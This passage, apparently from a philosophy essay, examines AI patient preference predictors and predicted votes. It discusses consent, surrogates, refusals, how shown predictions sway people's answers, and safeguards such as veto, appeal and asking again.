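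In a survey of 1,169 people, about 79 percent said they would want their doctors and family to use a preference predictor if they lost capacity in a car accident, and 15 percent said they would not (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*). A hospital that used a predictor for everyone would be acting against the wishes of the 15 percent, and it wouldn't know who they were.

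Surrogates have a different concern, about who should decide. Howard and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates, and 21 supported predictors. But a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Someone who holds that view rejects part of substituted judgement, and a more accurate predictor wouldn't change her mind.

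Another response is to help more people write directives. Earp and co-authors point to decades of disappointing results from advance care planning, including a review that found no evidence that it influences medical decisions at the end of life. Funer and Hempeler think such results call for better planning tools. Both sides could accept a suggestion that the 2026 article credits to Ballantyne and Style. A predictor would draft a directive while the person is well, and she would correct and sign it, so the document would express her own decision.

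### Other people's data and the patient's reasons

Some critics say that a decision made for a patient should rest only on reasons she would have accepted herself, and the choices of other people of her age and religion are unlikely to be among them. Earp and co-authors answer with the example of a grandfather who wouldn't want treatment in a coma if he had less than a 25 percent chance of full recovery. Knowing this helps his family respect his wishes even if nobody knows why he felt that way. That is enough when his situation matches the preference, but in a situation the preference doesn't cover, the family needs to know why he held it, as with the two patients who declined CPR for different reasons.

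A personalised predictor might give reasons for its predictions. Earp and co-authors imagine one that cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. The family could then judge how much weight the email deserves.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns such examples against the proposal ("P4" is short for the personalised predictor). Her argument is a dilemma:

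1. A patient's digital records either contain evidence of her own views that bears on the decision, or they don't.
2. If they do, people can examine that evidence directly, so the predictor is unnecessary.
3. If they don't, the predictor has to rely on patterns in other people's data, so it is unhelpful as a guide to her own values.

Marchegiani adds that the predictor would do harm in both cases. Fine-tuning discards information about when a remark was made, to whom, and whether it was a joke. And when a model has no relevant evidence, it can still produce an answer in the patient's style, which may convince a distressed family that the answer reflects her views. Marchegiani would instead build a retriever that searches the patient's records and quotes the relevant passages, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

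The 2026 replies to critics appeared a month before her article, so they don't answer it directly, but they do address the worry that a model will fall back on its general training. How far it does so depends on how developers fine-tune it, and Earp and co-authors want to settle that question by experiment.

The dilemma also omits evidence about the patient that doesn't mention treatment. Suppose a woman left a job because she hated supervision, refused home help after a hip operation, and moved out of her son's house to live alone. A search for remarks about ventilators would miss these facts, but each might be twice as common among people who would refuse long-term ventilation as among people who would accept it. In that case, if the facts are independent and she was otherwise equally likely to accept or refuse, they raise the odds of refusal to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

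Marchegiani could point out that "twice as common" comes from data on other people. But a daughter who infers from the same facts that her mother would hate a ventilator also relies on what she knows about people in general. The inference is about her mother because it starts from something her mother cared about. Marchegiani's example of a bad inference starts from Chinese takeaways and horror films, which have no such connection to the decision.

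So a predictor could be useful in cases between the dilemma's two extremes, if it can combine weak clues well. Research on digital twins gives only limited support for this, since extra personal data often improved predictions very little. Until someone shows that a model can combine such clues well for medical choices, the retriever is the safer tool, because a family can check a quotation more easily than a probability.

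### Do old messages show considered values?

People post what they want others to see, so a model that learns from their posts may learn how they liked to appear. Earp and co-authors would also use interviews, questionnaires and health records, and would let a person exclude her social media. They add that formal planning has the same weakness, since a patient talking to her doctor may stress family and faith and play down her wish for freedom. This is a fair point about directives, but it doesn't make the posts more reliable.

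The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the predictor should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and co-authors favor the choice that best fits her values. For example, if a patient refused injections only because she was terrified of needles, they don't think the predictor should recommend withholding intravenous drugs once she is unconscious. Their target is therefore closer to R(p) than to E.

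The main proposal for testing the predictor is to compare its predictions with what competent people say they would choose in hypothetical scenarios. Suppose 10 of 100 people would refuse an injection out of a fear that they consider irrational. A model that identified everyone's values perfectly would score 90 percent on this test, and a model that also predicted the fears would score 100 percent, so the test would favour the wrong model. Researchers could avoid this by scoring the model against the answers people give after a specified process of reflection.

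### A capable person who is busy

Now suppose the patient is well but in a meeting, and her clinic wants to know whether it can move her appointment. A prediction would still be quick and save her some trouble, but the clinic no longer needs one because it can ask her. The objection that a prediction is not her decision is much stronger here, because it would replace a decision she is able to make.

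A person may be happy to let a model answer a question for her if correcting its mistakes would take less time, on average, than answering herself. Suppose answering takes her two minutes, the model is right 90 percent of the time, and a mistake takes ten minutes to undo. Delegating then takes her one minute on average instead of two. The same calculation wouldn't justify letting the model book an operation for her, because she couldn't undo a mistaken operation in ten minutes.

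The calculation depends on how much she values her time and how much she minds mistakes, so she should make it herself. If she turns the service on, can see what it does and can turn it off, its authority comes from her, and the model's accuracy is her reason for granting it. If the clinic turned the service on without telling her, it would take a decision away from her even when the prediction was correct.

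### A citizen's predicted vote

A resident may let a model vote for her, but her consent gives her neighbours no reason to accept the result. If a town of 10,000 predicted everyone's vote on closing a school, and the predictions favoured closure by 5,200 to 4,800, people on the losing side would want to know why they should accept the decision.

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (a version of *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*), Lazar and Manuali (2024) ask what would be missing even if such predictions were accurate. They see the appeal of faithful AI proxies, because elected politicians often represent voters badly and proxies might provide some benefits of direct democracy with little effort from citizens. They think proxies are worth experimenting with, but doubt that they could replace democratic decisions.

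One reason is that the losers need to be able to see that the procedure is fair. After an ordinary vote, they can demand a recount. The town can check predicted votes only by asking people, and asking everyone would amount to holding the vote. A random sample of 400 wouldn't settle a result this close, because its standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the predicted majority is only 2 points above half.

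Lazar and Manuali also value voting as a way for citizens to control those who hold power. If a government runs the model that predicts the votes, it controls part of the process meant to keep it in check. Even if the model is accurate now, the government could change it later, so citizens would need an independent way to detect and stop such a change.

Lazar and Manuali's remaining concerns are about what people gain by taking part. Citizens don't develop political skills and virtues by delegating politics to a machine. Proxies built from an initial survey also keep people's views as they were at the time of the survey, whereas citizens who argue with each other can change their minds. A model that predicted R(p) would answer part of this criticism, because it would estimate how views would change. But Lazar and Manuali think that engaging with opponents and seeing the matter from their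 side is valuable in itself. Two neighbours would miss that experience if a model predicted, even correctly, that they would come to agree about the school and they never discussed it.

These arguments have less force when people would otherwise have no say. The food-donation system gives its participants influence over hundreds of small decisions that nobody would put to a vote. Lazar and Manuali themselves say that equality and control matter much more for the coercive power of the state than for the way chatbots talk. Most citizens of a representative democracy already take little part in individual decisions, so they may lose little when a system predicts their views on a minor regulation.

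When considering a law that binds everyone, a council could use accurate predictions to learn what its residents would probably think after studying the issue. The predictions would be good evidence, but they wouldn't make the law legitimate. Residents could vote to let predictions settle certain minor matters, and that vote would give the predictions some authority, provided residents could also vote to end the arrangement.

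*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) surveyed about 1,000 Americans on ways for society to settle moral disagreements, such as democratic votes and debates between well-meaning experts. Respondents were generally willing to accept the outcome, even if it went against their own view on a subject like abortion. In a follow-up survey, agreement fell sharply when AIs replaced the human decision-makers.

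The fall suggests that people care about who does the reflecting as well as how. They may distrust AI systems' competence, which better evidence could change, or they may believe that people should decide such questions themselves, which better evidence might not change. They were also stating preferences about imagined situations, and someone who approves of expert debates in a survey may feel differently when one goes against her.

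### When she says no

Suppose a 60-year-old woman with a badly infected foot understands her situation and refuses an amputation. A model predicts, with 95 percent confidence, that she would agree to it after a week of talking to surgeons and people who have had the operation.

If the model is well calibrated, this is important evidence. Her surgeon should offer her those conversations soon and make sure she knows why. But the prediction doesn't permit the surgeon to operate, because it is that she would consent after p, and she hasn't gone through p. Even if every such prediction were right, operating now would mean operating on someone who refuses.

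The arguments that supported prediction in the earlier cases don't apply here. The surgeon can ask her, which was impossible with the unconscious patient, and a prediction would save her no trouble because she has already answered. The remaining argument is that her reflective preference is a better guide to her good than her present one. Enoch asks why anyone should defer to an idealised self, and even a good reason to defer would not entitle others to enforce that self's choice. She might also decline the conversations. The surgeon can explain what she may be missing, but a prediction that she would later be glad of the conversations doesn't oblige her to take part.

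When a patient is afraid of needles, what others may decide for her depends on whether she can decide for herself. If she is unconscious, a surrogate can reasonably conclude that she wouldn't want to die because of her fear. A doctor can offer her help with the fear or another way to take the drug if she is awake and capable, but she can still refuse.

Some patients fall between these cases. A delirious man who keeps pulling out his drip lacks the capacity to refuse treatment, but Earp and co-authors say doctors should still look into what an incapacitated patient wants now. His present wishes may be a clue to his earlier ones and may also matter in their own right. If he is likely to recover within days, doctors can use the prediction to choose a treatment that keeps his options open, then ask him what he wants once he recovers.

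### When people see the prediction

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, studied an AI agent for advance care planning and found 86.7 percent agreement between the agent and its users. They suggest that such agents could act as personal advocates who come to understand their users over time. But someone who sees a prediction may adopt it, so her agreement with it is not the same as the accuracy of a prediction she hasn't seen.

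Let a be the share of people whose own answer would have matched the prediction, and q the share of the others who go along with it once they see it. The measured agreement is

a + (1 − a)q.

If q were 0.5, a true accuracy of about 73 percent would be enough to produce 86.7 percent agreement. Nobody knows what q was here, but researchers could estimate it by randomly assigning people to see the prediction either before or after they answer.

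Someone who is torn might follow whatever prediction they are shown. Suppose a patient would say yes to CPR if a model predicted yes, and no if it predicted no. Either prediction would be correct if she saw it, so a designer can't use accuracy to decide which one to show her, and whoever chooses the prediction also chooses her answer. Other people may resent a prediction and do the opposite, and then no prediction they see can be right.

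This influence isn't always harmful. A woman who reads a draft directive and thinks "I would never say that" has learned something about herself, and the prediction has become part of p. It would help to show her the arguments for each option and the passages the draft is based on, and to let her answer before she sees the model's estimate.

A prediction can influence surrogates too. The 2026 article cites Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues, who worry that families facing a painful choice will find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer. Another critic fears that relatives who disagree with the model will feel they have to justify themselves. Earp and co-authors reply that doctors already expect relatives to give reasons, and that a disagreement might show that a surrogate is following his own wishes instead of the patient's.

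Doctors should also record what the son thinks his mother would want before they show him the model's answer. When the family and the rule each had 78 percent accuracy, their agreement was informative because their errors were independent. If the son sees the prediction first and adopts it, his agreement adds no information.

### Consent, veto, appeal and asking again

| Safeguard | Objection it helps to meet | Where it falls short |
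|---|---|---|
| Consent: the person agrees beforehand to the predictor, the data it uses and the role it will have | A correct guess is not her decision | Many patients will never have considered it, and one person's consent can't bind others |
| Veto: she or her surrogate can set the prediction aside | A prediction should not override her present refusal or exclude her family | A surrogate may be mistaken or put his own interests first |
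| Appeal: an independent person reviews the evidence and can reverse the decision | The prediction may rest on other people's reasons or on an old joke | Fine-tuning can make it nearly impossible to trace an answer to particular data |
| Re-asking: doctors or officials ask her again whenever she can answer | Old messages may not show what she now thinks | Some patients never regain capacity |

The predictor that Earp and co-authors propose already has several of these safeguards. It would be optional, would at first need explicit consent for each type of data, and would leave human surrogates and doctors responsible for the decision. But a patient without family or friends has nobody close to her who can veto the prediction. Some writers have proposed giving an algorithm the authority to decide in such cases. If an independent advocate could question the prediction, it would remain evidence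 rather than become the decision, though in an emergency there may be no time to appoint one.

In politics, a veto could be a right to replace one's predicted vote with a real one. People with more free time would use this right more. Suppose a town has 500 residents with plenty of time and 500 with very little, and the model gets 50 votes wrong in each group. If 80 percent of the first group check their votes and 20 percent of the second do, 10 errors remain in the first group and 40 in the second. The model was equally accurate for both groups, but the veto leaves four times as many errors among the people with less time. To prevent this, the town would have to contact them and ask how they want to vote.
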